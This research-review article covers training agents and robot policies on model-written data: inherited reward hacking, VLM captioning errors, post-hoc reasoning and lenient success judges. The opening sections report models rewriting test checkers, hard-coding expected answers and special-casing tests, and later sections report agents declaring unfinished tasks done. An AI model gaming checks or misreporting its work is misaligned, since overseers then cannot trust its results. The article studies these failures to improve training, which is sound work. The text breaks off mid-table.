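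The students seem to have learned to cheat occasionally during the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. A test between the two stages would have shown little wrong. The students' method of cheating also resembled the teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without o4-mini's examples changed the target instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

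Not every model picked up the habit. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test with 2,000 training examples, three small models generally started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. The habit also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. The model mostly did this by writing the expected answers into its solutions, so it had learned something more general than how to overwrite one file.

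Unlike the deletion habit, cheating could be filtered out. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating trajectory before the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. The cheats were visible in the data, but finding them required an exact check of the answers, which is possible for few real tasks.

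### Correct outcomes with bad reasoning

But removing every cheat from the data isn't always enough. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so an honest solution would fail it. Cheating meant adding a special case to pass that test. When told to pass the tests even if that required special cases, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

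After training on honest answers with the instruction removed from the prompts, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. The difference probably came from the reasoning written before each answer. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and nearly a third stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect tests but wrote correct code. With the instruction gone, the model learned from the training data to think about the tests without being asked.

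Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. For every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The effect therefore isn't purely subliminal, and much of it probably comes from the content of the reasoning.

Readers of the post objected that nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, a test that would show whether the reasoning was responsible. One reader suggested that the filter favours problems that are hard to cheat on, where a response that merely discusses cheating may be among the most dishonest possible. Another disputed the claim that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats, because the cheats in that comparison kept the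 instruction. The final dataset had only 146 examples, and the experiment covered one type of task. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Agent developers could still create the same conditions by accident if they told a teacher model to finish each task by any means, kept only the runs that succeeded without misbehaviour, and left the instruction out of the student's training data. Azarbal has since proposed using the effect in reverse, by generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them under one that allows it.

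Askin and colleagues report similar evidence from production training systems, where filtering out episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that appeared later.

### Is there comparable evidence for robots?

All these results for agents come from models that read and write text. No study appears to have tested whether a hidden habit can pass through cleaned data into a robot policy or a VLA.

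The nearest evidence concerns vision-language models, on which VLAs are built. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on number sequences from teachers prompted to love a particular animal, colour, pattern, art style or object. After this training, which included no images, 53 of the 56 students represented unrelated images as slightly closer to images of the teacher's favourite. For animals and colours, the shift was about 5% of the distance between images of the favourite and images of other things in its category. Students of teachers that hated the subject shifted just as much, so the students mainly picked up the subject rather than the attitude to it. This shift could in principle affect a robot's actions, but the paper did not test any model that acts.

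The only evidence from VLAs themselves concerns errors that remain in the data. In *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student learned from OpenVLA, which sometimes opened and closed the gripper for no reason. In one recording of 240 frames, the teacher reversed the gripper 27 times and the student once. The paper attributes the difference to descriptions of each task phase, such as "grasping", that a VLM supplied during training. The student may also have averaged out the teacher's errors, because they were contradictory commands for nearly identical images rather than a consistent habit.

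The choice of labeller probably affects the risk. Fara-1.5 uses GPT-5.4 to teach Qwen models, so subliminal learning through a shared base model is unlikely, although cheats that pass the filter could still reach the students. The risk is greater when one model is both teacher and student, as in Feng and colleagues' navigation system and in UI-TARS, which trained on its own labels. An inverse dynamics model trained from scratch shares no base model with the policy and infers what someone else did, so it has less opportunity to pass on its own preferences.

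## What goes wrong when a model writes the instructions and the reasoning?

A wrong instruction is easier to find than a hidden habit, but the largest datasets are too big for people to check, and VLMs now write many of the instructions in them. In published tests, VLMs have often misdescribed a third or more of the clips. Training on VLM descriptions has still tended to improve policies, partly because wrong descriptions do more harm in some uses than in others.

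### From video to instruction

Hindsight labelling starts by cutting a recording into segments. A VLM receives frames from each segment and writes a caption, which becomes the instruction for the actions in that segment. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses segments of equal length, and its VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, describes how the grippers and the objects they handle change from the start of a segment to its end. The policy then learns to produce movements that turn the current scene into the one in the caption.

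Cutting recordings at fixed intervals is fast, but a cut can fall in the middle of an action, such as when a gripper is carrying a cup to the sink. "Put the cup in the sink" would then misdescribe the first segment, while "the cup leaves the table and moves towards the sink" would be accurate. Captions that describe changes therefore suit fixed segments better than commands do. But people give robots commands, so Xiaomi trains the model again on about 10,000 hours of recordings with ordinary instructions. For most of these hours, people mark where each segment starts and ends, and Qwen3.5 writes only the wording.

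Other pipelines start from recordings that already have an instruction and add detail. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to add sub-goals, a method they call TREAD. Gemini first plans the steps from the original instruction and the opening frame. It then estimates from the whole video when each step starts and ends. Finally, it rewords each step using details of the scene. For example, "pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". The team got poor results when they asked Gemini to divide the video into steps without a plan.

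*How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeMiAn, a system in which a VLM writes four descriptions of the same segment, one each for the physical motion, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm and the purpose of the segment. The VLM works from up to ten frames, the task, a list of objects and the labels of neighbouring segments. Each description costs about a tenth of a cent.

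### Common mistakes

In *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*, Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini models on videos of people and robots handling objects, and published many of the models' errors. They work for Scale, which sells annotation.

| Type of error | What happened in the clip | What the VLM wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb | Someone screwed a bulb into a socket | "Turn on the lightbulb" |
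| Wrong destination | Someone stacked a blue book on a green one | "Put the book on the table" |
| Wrong moment | A knife went into a utensil organizer | "Pick up the knife from the table" |
| Wrong direction | A bottle came out of a bag | "Put the bottle into the plastic bag" |

The knife caption describes an action that probably happened just before the one the clip was meant to show. Clips usually include the hand's approach and retreat, and the people who marked the boundaries were sometimes up to a second off, so a neighbouring action can fall inside the clip.

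Choghari and colleagues tried to help the VLM by supplying the previous step's caption as context, but this led to the light bulb error and lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.8%. In two thirds of the new errors on the second step of a recording, the first step's caption had been correct. The VLM appears to have guessed what would logically come next instead of describing the frames. Such errors can be easy to miss because the captions make sense as a sequence.

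Captions can also lose information without being false. In one TREAD example, the task was to put a chocolate pudding to the left of a plate. The machine-written steps call the pudding "the small rectangular object" and end by placing it "on the table". The prompt can also contain mistakes. In one worked example that TREAD's prompt gives Gemini, the task is to put a mug on the left plate, but the steps move it to the right plate.

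Repetitive wording is harder to call an error, because every label may be correct. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a robot dataset with only 104 instructions for 39,350 recordings, as well as crowd-sourced recordings with labels such as "Test run". Its developers had a VLM rewrite the instructions in their datasets, each time with a randomly chosen target length, which raised the number of distinct instructions from 71,121 to 146,485. The count doesn't measure accuracy, and asking for a longer instruction could lead the VLM to add details it can't see clearly.

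Human labels have similar faults. *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024) notes that one instruction in BridgeData V2, a widely used collection of robot recordings, is just a link to a YouTube video. Crowd workers labelling recordings for *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021), an early work on hindsight labelling, often couldn't tell what the robot was doing, and some wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure. Removing those recordings was important for performance on a real robot.

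### Outcomes that nobody intended

A caption can describe the outcome correctly and still misstate what the person was trying to do. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on an agent that plays 3D video games, contrasts two ways of collecting instructions. In the first, one person plays freely and later describes the recording. The paper acknowledges that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent". In the second, one person gives live instructions while watching another play, so the instruction comes before the actions and helps cause them. A VLM that captions someone else's video has less information about the purpose than the player, who may remember it.

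This matters because an outcome can follow from a poor choice of action. A policy trained on hindsight labels learns how often each action a came before the labelled outcome g in a situation s:

P(a | s, g) = P(g | s, a) · P(a | s) / P(g | s)

The factor P(a | s) is how often players in state s took action a, for whatever reason. Suppose players bump into a stiff door 900 times and turn its handle 100 times. Bumping opens the door 10% of the time and turning the handle opens it 90% of the time, so each produces 90 openings. Half of the recordings labelled "open the door" show someone bumping into it. A policy that copies this even split will open the door only 50% of the time, even though every label is true. Players who had been asked to open the door would presumably have tried the handle much more often.

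*SIMA 2* presents the contrast as a reason for collecting both kinds of data. It doesn't give an error rate for either, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. The problem is probably small when a robot operator deliberately demonstrates one task, and larger in free play.

### How often are captions wrong?

The Scale benchmark contains about 2,300 short clips. A language model compared each caption with a human-written label and counted it as correct only if the verb, the object and the destination or source were all right. Given the raw video, Gemini captioned 28.7% of clips correctly. Grids of frames raised this to 49.2%, and close-ups of the hands with frames from before and after the clip raised it to 61.0%. The best result was 63.7%, from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra reasoning and a rule for when to write "stack" instead of "put".

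Even with the best setup, more than a third of the captions failed. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that captioning is hard, and the test was strict. "Put the packet on top of the other packet" failed if the reference used "stack", though a robot would probably do the right thing with either. But the task was also easier than in a fully automatic pipeline, because people had already marked where each clip began and ended. The figures also come from single runs with one family of models.

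Most of the errors seem to be systematic. About 26% of the clips failed in every setup the team tried, which would account for roughly 70% of the best setup's errors. Some of these clips show objects that look identical, and others show actions that still frames can't distinguish, such as taking something out of a bag versus putting it in. Asking the same model again won't average out these errors. In a breakdown of 890 failures from one setup, 82% involved a wrong object, destination or source, and 63% involved a wrong verb.

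The 2024 paper that found the YouTube link gives some idea of how much automatic segmentation reduces label accuracy. Its system, NILS, combines several models that detect objects, track their movement and write the label. Human evaluators accepted 84% of its labels when the researchers supplied the correct segment boundaries, but only 66% when NILS had to find the boundaries itself. With the correct boundaries, GPT-4o reached 51% and Gemini 1.5 only 16%. These VLMs often recognised the object but got the order of events wrong. Both models are now old, and the two tests used different videos and criteria, so comparing the results can't show how much VLMs have improved.

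Direct audits of the big public robot datasets are scarce, but Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *ProcVLM*. They screened data from 30 datasets for visual quality and clear instructions, then used VLMs to divide about 400,000 recordings into sub-tasks. To reduce annotation noise in the final stage of training, they hand-picked about 15,000 recordings whose sub-tasks closely matched the video. They evidently didn't trust all of the machine-written labels, but we can't infer an error rate from the selection because they also wanted to keep a variety of tasks.

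### Do machine-written descriptions improve policies?

In the largest test, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies on different mixtures of data and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on real robots. Some policies also learned to write descriptions of the robot's movements. The team produced the training descriptions either with a script, which turned changes in the gripper's position into fixed phrases, or with GPT-5, which received frames, the task and the script's output.

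Descriptions from GPT-5 and from a script both made policies better at unseen tasks, at following instructions and at coping with changes in appearance, but neither made a statistically significant difference on familiar tasks. GPT-5's descriptions helped more with unseen tasks and with following instructions, although the scripted ones, which used logged positions, were probably more accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute GPT-5's advantage to its more varied language and richer descriptions of objects. When training had two phases, the descriptions helped only in the first.

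These policies learned to produce the descriptions as an extra training task, separate from their actions. A wrong caption could therefore teach the model a false fact about an image without directly linking a request to the wrong movement. In Xiaomi's pipeline and in TREAD, the caption is the policy's instruction, so an error can affect its behaviour more directly.

The evidence for TREAD is weaker. Kuramshin and colleagues fine-tuned two existing policies, Octo and π₀-FAST, on part of the LIBERO-100 set of simulated tasks, with and without TREAD's added sub-goals and reworded instructions. On familiar single-step tasks with new wording, training with TREAD raised success from 82% to 91% for Octo and from 47% to 67% for π₀-FAST, but the standard errors for π₀-FAST were 20 and 14 points. For familiar instructions in new scenes, Octo gained 15 points and π₀-FAST gained 6 on single-step tasks,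 but neither completed any two-step tasks after training with TREAD. Averaged over all tests, the gains were 6 and 4 points, with standard errors of about 10. Rewording didn't help consistently, since π₀-FAST did better on the rephrased single-step tasks when trained with sub-goals alone (77%).

DeMiAn raised average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks from 44% to 49%. This gain also required a second small model that writes a suitable description when the robot starts a task. With a policy built on a video-generating model, success rose only from 18% to 19%. The effect of each kind of description varied greatly between tasks. Descriptions of motion raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%, and at closing a toaster oven from 60% to 74%. Descriptions of the scene lowered success with the toaster oven to 52%, so even an accurate caption can give the policy the wrong information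 for a task.

### Training on deliberately wrong instructions

These experiments add text to recordings but don't vary how much of it is wrong. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) took clean demonstrations from LIBERO and deliberately gave 30% of them the instruction for another task. In one version, they mislabelled recordings that resembled those of the other task. In a second version, they mislabelled clusters of similar recordings, to imitate an annotator who repeats the same mistake. They then trained small policies on the corrupted data, and on the same data after a detection method had removed the suspicious recordings.

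| LIBERO test | Trained on corrupted data | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| Object, with a different object requested | 15.0% | 30.9% |

Filtering had its largest effect in the Goal set, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene and only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object set, the layout of the scene is enough to identify the task, and the policy trained on corrupted data did as well as any. Its weakness appeared only when Holk and colleagues kept the scene and asked for a different object. The policy then grasped the object that usually went with the scene in 40.3% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the policy trained on filtered data. Ordinary tests can therefore miss the damage that wrong instructions do.

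A similar pattern appears when the instruction is wrong at test time instead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that replacing the nouns in an instruction had a limited effect on two leading VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, in three of the LIBERO sets and a larger effect in the Goal set.

Filtering also removes demonstrations, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the labels. On a real robot, Holk and colleagues kept all the demonstrations and replaced only the instructions that their method had flagged. Success on simple tabletop actions rose from 59 to 72 of 80 attempts. In a second setting with a bottle and a mug, it rose from 25 to 31 of 40, which could be chance. In these tests, 30% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were completely random. Such errors should do little harm to a policy that has enough data and always takes its most likely action. But the first dataset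 had only 1,260 demonstrations, and π₀.₅, the model they trained, generates movements from random starting noise, so it may sometimes make a movement it learned from a wrong label.

The experiments have no policy trained on the original clean labels, so they show how much damage the method repaired but not how much the corruption caused in total. The LIBERO success rates also don't separate the two kinds of corruption, so they can't show whether clustered errors are worse for a policy than the others.

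The NILS researchers tested the effect of errors that arose naturally by training Octo on the same BridgeData recordings with labels from people, NILS or Gemini. In simulation, the robot correctly grounded the instruction (roughly, acted on what the words referred to) in 41.7% of attempts with human labels, 29.6% with NILS labels and 11% with Gemini labels. Success rates were below 5% for all three. On a real robot, the policies trained on human and NILS labels did about equally well, at 60% and 63% over 30 attempts each.

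### Do wrong labels explain why policies ignore instructions?

VLAs often fail to follow an instruction that departs from their training data, and wrong labels are an obvious possible cause. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied these failures in π₀.₅ after fine-tuning on LIBERO, by changing the instruction or the scene so that the robot had to do something new. For example, when the demonstrations had put a bowl on a cabinet and the new instruction asked for a plate, the robot still moved the bowl. In 381 such tests, the robot repeated the original task 52% of the time, did another familiar task 15% of the time, and at least approximately followed the new requirement 27% of the time.

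Changing the instruction sometimes made the policy switch to a different familiar task, so it wasn't simply ignoring the words. When the researchers moved an object by ten centimetres, the arm followed it, so the policy wasn't replaying fixed movements either. They describe the instruction as a key that selects a known routine, which the robot then adjusts to what it sees.

Their explanation applies even when the labels are correct. H(T | x) is the uncertainty about the task T that remains once x is known. In LIBERO's demonstrations it is close to zero when x is the instruction and, in every set except Goal, also when x is the scene, so either one is enough to identify the task in those sets. Each instruction also comes with a narrow range of movements. A policy can fit such data perfectly without learning to combine words and images, and more demonstrations of the same kind hardly help.

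As a remedy, Chen and colleagues tested adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement because the scene has changed. Together with a training method that pairs each demonstration with its counterpart, this raised success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, with the same number of demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40. *CAST* (2025) instead keeps the scene the same and has a VLM write alternative instructions, with new actions to match. This roughly doubled success compared with similar VLAs trained without the added data, even though the paper calls the machine-written labels imperfect.

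In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a related imbalance: each recording pairs hundreds of images and actions with a single instruction, so a network that starts with no knowledge of movement learns to act from the images alone. They first trained the action-producing part of the network without language, then added instructions. This raised success from 56% to 84% in a pick-and-place test with unseen objects.

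In all these experiments, policies improved without anyone correcting wrong labels. LIBERO's own instructions are essentially correct, so label errors aren't necessary for this kind of failure, but the corruption experiment shows that they can make it worse. It is unclear how much they contribute in large VLAs, because π₀.₅ also learned from a huge amount of earlier data whose labels nobody has audited. Running Chen and colleagues' tests on two policies that differ only in the accuracy of their training instructions would give a much clearer answer.

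Accurate, detailed instructions don't guarantee that a policy will follow them either. *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully robots follow instructions, derived detailed commands from the simulator's records, so their content should have been correct. Policies trained on these commands, and given new ones by a VLM during the task, did worse than policies given plain instructions on a measure stricter than task success.

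### Reasoning written for actions already taken

A recording of someone playing a game doesn't include the player's thoughts. To teach SIMA 2 to reason and converse while acting, Google DeepMind selected a relatively small set of good recordings and had Gemini Pro write internal reasoning and dialogue for them. The developers call the result bridge data because it connects language with low-level actions. The text had to be consistent with what the player saw and did.

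That requirement excludes explanations based on things the agent couldn't see, but it can't establish why the player acted. If a player turned left because they remembered the map, Gemini might cite a red house on the left, and the explanation would still fit the recording. The reasoning Claude wrote for the AgentNet desktop recordings has the same limitation, because Claude was given each click before explaining it.

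An invented reason may still help a policy. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached its decision. SIMA 2 can take the instruction to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", write that this means the red house, and walk there. Such reasoning can be useful even if the people in the training data never had those thoughts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate, but it also has a much stronger base model and extra reinforcement learning, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the bridge data.

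The risk is that the text and the actions come apart. Policies that reason before acting, a technique known as embodied chain-of-thought, typically learn from a loss with two parts:

L = λ₁ · L(reasoning) + λ₂ · L(action)

The first part rewards matching the written reasoning, and the second rewards matching the recorded action. If the image and the instruction are enough to predict the action, the policy can do well on both parts without using its reasoning to choose the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) found that its policy wrote the correct plan 100% of the time on familiar tasks, but that getting the robot's movements to carry out the plan was far harder. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that supervised training can't guarantee that the text will influence the action, however good the reasoning data is.

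A policy that does rely on its reasoning can be misled by it. The model that wrote the training text had access to what happened next, so its explanations nearly always point to the right action. The policy has to write its own explanation before acting, without that information, and a confident mistake in the first sentence can lead it to the wrong object. Reasoning can also make a policy less successful. In DeMiAn, descriptions of each segment's purpose lowered success at closing the toaster oven from 60% to 40%.

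*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* tries to close the gap with a critic, a model that scores whether the reasoning matches what the cameras show and whether each step follows from the last. Using this score as a reward for a driving policy improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. The policy also responded 1.6 times as well to rare, deliberately altered situations. But the critic evaluates only the text and the behaviour, so a fluent explanation that had no influence on the decision could still earn a high score. A more direct test would be to change the reasoning but not the image, and see whether the robot acts differently.

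## What goes wrong when a model judges which attempts succeeded?

A wrong verdict from a success judge changes which attempts the policy learns from, whereas a wrong caption changes what it learns from them. Developers use the verdicts either to filter the data, which is simpler, or as rewards. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives every step of an accepted robot attempt a weight of 1 and every step of a rejected one a weight of 0, then trains the policy by supervised learning. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a VLM scores whole attempts generated by a video model, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards. A filter's mistakes stay the same once the data has been collected, but a policy in reinforcement learning can change its behaviour in ways that cause the judge to make more mistakes.

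### Agreement bias

Models used as judges tend to approve failed attempts. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They had 14 models judge about 1,300 attempts at tasks from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of simulated shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites. The agents had succeeded in 22% of the OSWorld tasks and 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks. Each judge received the screenshots and actions, then chose between success, partial success and failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. The benchmarks' scripts, which check the state of the computer or website, supplied the correct answers.

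| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| An OpenAI o4 model | 88% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |

The twelve judges other than GPT-5 and the o4 model caught between 34% and 65% of failures. In one type of task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature. It searched for the product, clicked the first result and put it in the cart, without sorting by price or checking out. The judge approved this attempt and wrote a justification.

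The bias appeared even when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and the judges didn't see what the agent had written about its progress, so models' occasional preference for their own writing doesn't explain it. The bias also persisted across 28 scoring templates. Removing the middle option, so that judges had to choose between success and failure, made it worse. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash then caught 36% of failures, down from 47%.

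Andrade and colleagues point out that the same models can describe quite well what a good attempt would look like. They suspect that pretraining, or later training on human approval, makes it hard for the models to use this knowledge when judging an actual attempt, but they didn't test either cause.

Majority voting didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash catch failures on OSWorld. It caught 63% when asked once and 62% when asked eight times and the most common answer was used. If each verdict had independently had a 63% chance of being correct, a majority of nine would have caught about 79%, so the judge must have been making mostly the same mistakes on the same attempts. Extra reasoning raised the figure to 73%, but adding voting to that lowered it to 71%.

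### Do newer models judge better?

The best models of 2026 catch more failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts at web, phone, Ubuntu and Windows tasks. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successes and caught 88.9% of the failures. GPT-5.5 did about as well, at 91.8% and 87.8%. Cheaper open models were still very lenient, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 46.3% of the failures.

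GPT-5 caught 87.9% of failures here, ten points more than in the earlier study, so some of the improvement over the 2025 results comes from the test itself. Wrong approvals still outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. A few models had become strict instead. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 87.2% of failures but accepted only 80.9% of successes.

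Sun and colleagues also assembled 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human labellers had disagreed. In many of them, the agent failed but ended by announcing that it had finished. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the cases correctly. A judge that rejected every attempt would have done about as well, because 70% of the set were failures. Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of the failures. These figures don't describe ordinary data, because the set was chosen to be difficult, but they show which failures are likely to get through a filter.

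Combining strong judges added little here too, because they tended to be wrong about the same attempts. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge. For 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but there is no way to tell from a vote which one.

Models released since then have done well in a more structured role. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks each criterion of a task separately, and reports that it decided 97% of criteria correctly with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system passed 21 criteria that the agent had not met and failed 44 that it had, so the errors no longer leaned towards approval. With Claude Opus 5, it wrongly passed 60 and wrongly failed 39, so the errors still leaned that way. A whole attempt is harder to judge than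 one criterion. If a task has eight criteria and the errors are independent, 97% accuracy on each gives a fully correct assessment only 78% of the time.

Cost limits the use of the best judges. Sun and colleagues estimate that a short reinforcement-learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 or $2,300 from GPT-5.5. The small judge they trained would cost about $68, but it caught only 57.6% of the failures in the hard set.

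### What a filter keeps

A judge that rejects most failures can still leave a dataset made up mostly of failures. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of successes and rejected 63% of failures. If an agent succeeded in 220 of 1,000 attempts, a judge with these rates would keep about 213 of the successes and 289 of the 780 failures. Only about 43% of the 502 attempts in the filtered dataset would be successes.

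The judge was 71% accurate in this test, but that figure is misleading because about 70% of its correct verdicts were rejections, and rejected attempts don't enter the dataset. A judge that rejected every attempt would have been 78% accurate but produced no training data.

The general formula uses the agent's success rate s, the share t of successes that the judge accepts and the share f of failures that it accepts. The share of kept attempts that are genuine is

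st / (st + (1 − s)f)

The filter multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by t/f, which is about 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on OSWorld and 8.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the full *OSReward* set. The next table shows the effect of both factors for agents with different success rates.

| Agent's success rate | Genuine successes among attempts kept by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Genuine successes among attempts kept by Claude Opus 4.8 |
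|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 30% |
| 10% | 23% | 48% |
| 22% | 43% | 70% |
| 50% | 72% | 89% |
| 80% | 91% | 97% |

The filter works worst for weak agents and hard tasks, where developers most need new data. If an agent succeeds 22% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of those successes, the judge must accept fewer than 3% of failures for 90% of the kept attempts to be real successes. The table holds each judge's error rates constant across agent success rates, but *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) finds that a better policy's remaining failures can be harder to detect.

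Averages over a benchmark also hide differences between tasks. If the agent never solves a task, every attempt the filter keeps for it is a failure, and the student has no correct examples of that task to outweigh the wrong ones. A false positive can still contain many useful steps, as when an agent changes the right setting but doesn't save it. But if the agent ended by declaring the task finished, the student learns to declare tasks finished too early.

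Wrong rejections also change the mix of tasks in the training data. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges miss successes that leave no visible trace, such as a setting that changes internally, and successes whose evidence appears only in earlier screenshots. Filtering with such a judge would tend to remove whole types of task.

The 43% figure may be somewhat too low, because the OSWorld scripts also misgrade some attempts. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed attempts that the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 of them were successes. In one, the agent had correctly changed Chrome's language to Korean, but through shell commands instead of the menus. If 5% of the 780 apparent failures were really successes, and the judge accepted nearly all of those, about half of the kept attempts would be real successes, which is still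 poor for a dataset meant to contain only successes.

### Making the judge stricter

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called self-grounded verification, in which the judge describes what a good attempt should involve before it sees the actual attempt. It bases this description on its own knowledge, the task and the opening screenshot. It then evaluates the full attempt with the description in its prompt. Doing both in a single step worked less well, because the model fitted its description to the attempt.

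On OSWorld, this raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught from 63% to 81%, and lowered the share of successes it accepted from 97% to 92%. In the 1,000-attempt example, the filter would remove about 140 more failures but also 11 more successes, and 58% of the kept attempts would be real successes. With extra reasoning as well, the judge caught 86% of failures, and 65% of the kept attempts would be real successes. Across both benchmarks, the share of failures GPT-5 caught rose from 78% to 87%, while the share of successes it accepted fell by only one percentage point.

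The method needs one extra model call and no training. It also did better on the web tasks than a judge given criteria that people wrote for that benchmark. Some of the attempts it rejects may deserve rejection even though the scripts count them as successes, because the scripts pass an agent that buys the first search result if that happens to be the cheapest product.

A developer can also make a judge more conservative by raising its threshold for accepting an attempt. In *VLAW*, the judge accepts an attempt only if the probability it gives to the answer "yes" exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold helps only if the judge usually gives higher probabilities to real successes than to failures. Guo and colleagues found the VLM they used as a judge too inaccurate without further training, so they first trained it on robot attempts labelled as successes or failures. The final policy was 11.6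 points better when its training included accepted attempts from a video simulator. This gain depended on the simulator as well as the judge, so it can't be credited to the threshold.

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), a system that trains computer-use agents without human labels, asks a judge model four times whether an attempt succeeded and accepts the attempt only if every answer is "success". Compared with asking once, this raised precision (the share of accepted attempts that had actually succeeded) from 53.7% to 61.5%, but lowered recall (the share of successful attempts that were accepted) from 61.7% to 51.1%.

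Requiring unanimity is stricter than requiring a majority, but it mostly removes mistakes the judge is unsure about. If the judge approves an attempt with probability p each time, four independent answers all approve it with probability p⁴. A failure that the judge approves half the time passes all four 6% of the time, while one that it approves 90% of the time still passes 66% of the time. A real success that it approves 80% of the time passes only 41% of the time.

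Another approach is to give the judge better evidence. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application itself and can abstain when the evidence is insufficient. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it wrongly accepted 7.7% of failures, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary VLM judge, and accepted more of the real successes. It reached a verdict on 82% of attempts and was right about 95.1% of those. Inspecting the application could catch cases like those in *WindowsWorld* (2026), where a judge approved an action because another window hid its actual result. But it requires access to the application, which old recordings can't provide.

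*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) leaves the judge as it is and corrects the reward using its measured error rates. A standard correction of this kind replaces the verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − f) / (t − f)

If the judge accepts 97% of real successes (t = 0.97) and 37% of failures (f = 0.37), an accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of 1.05 and a rejected one gets −0.62. Real successes then average 1 and failures average 0, but only if the error rates are the same for every kind of attempt. Agreement bias probably breaks that assumption, and a failure that the judge always approves would still get 1.05 every time. The correction also has no effect in methods such as ZeroGUI's, which rescale the rewards within each group of attempts.

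### How the errors affect a trained policy

A better judge is useful only if it leads to a better agent, and few studies have directly tested whether it does. Yang and colleagues trained separate agents with different versions of their judge and tested them on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and VLC. They had measured each version's precision and recall on a set of hand-labelled attempts. The table converts these figures into counts per 100 attempts that really succeeded.

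| What the judge received | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
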